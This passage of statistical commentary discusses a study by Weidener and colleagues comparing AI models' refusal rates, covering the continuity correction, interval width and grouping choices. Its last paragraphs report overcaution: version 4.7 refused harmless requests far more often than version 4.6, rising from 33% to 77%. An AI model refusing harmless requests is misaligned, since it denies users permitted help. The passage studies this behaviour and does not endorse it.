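$$\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

In 703 matched attempts, each version refused three times when the other did not, so the observed difference is zero and an exact version of the test gives a p-value of 1. The figure of 0.683 comes entirely from the 1 in the formula, a correction that doesn't suit a balanced result.

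The p-value also doesn't show how precise this comparison is. With three differences between the versions in each direction, the 95% interval for the change in the refusal rate is about ±0.7 pp. With 300 in each direction, the p-value would have been just as unremarkable, but the interval would have been about ±6.8 pp. The ±0.7 pp figure treats all attempts as independent, although there were five per request. No request went from mostly refused to mostly answered or the reverse, so none can have shifted by more than two attempts, and even the least favourable grouping of the differences gives an interval of only about ±0.9 pp.

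Weidener and colleagues could therefore have made the much stronger claim that the two versions' refusal rates differ by less than about 1 pp on requests like these. That is good evidence of practical equivalence for anyone who considers such a change negligible. They set no equivalence margin in advance, so reporting the bound is safer than declaring the versions equivalent.

Version 4.7 mostly refused 23 requests that version 4.6 had mostly answered, and no requests changed in the other direction. Counting each request once, the refusal rate rose by 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 22 points. This would count as a change under all the rules at any margin below 10 points.

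The study also shows that the interval for a comparison between providers depends on how the answers are grouped. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The 95% interval for this ratio ran from 14.6 to 30.3 when Weidener and colleagues grouped the answers by request, and from 5.7 to 77.6 when they grouped them by model. The wider interval suits a claim about providers better, because the comparison rests on 18 models, however many answers each one gave.

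Almost all of the overall rise in refusals from version 4.6 to version 4.7 came from harmless requests, where the refusal rate rose from 33% to 77%. Both versions refused every request with the most dangerous targets, so a team that tested only those would have seen no difference between them.
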